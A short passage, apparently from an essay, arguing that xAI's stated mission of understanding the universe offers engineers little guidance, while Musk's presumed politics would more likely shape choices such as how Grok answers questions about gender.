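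The predictions about direction are less certain because the experiments barely address it. The politics would probably guide xAI's staff better than the official mission does. The words "understand the universe" don't help an engineer choose between a project on dark matter and one on video, since they rule out neither. But an engineer deciding how Grok should answer a question about gender can make a good guess at what Musk would like.
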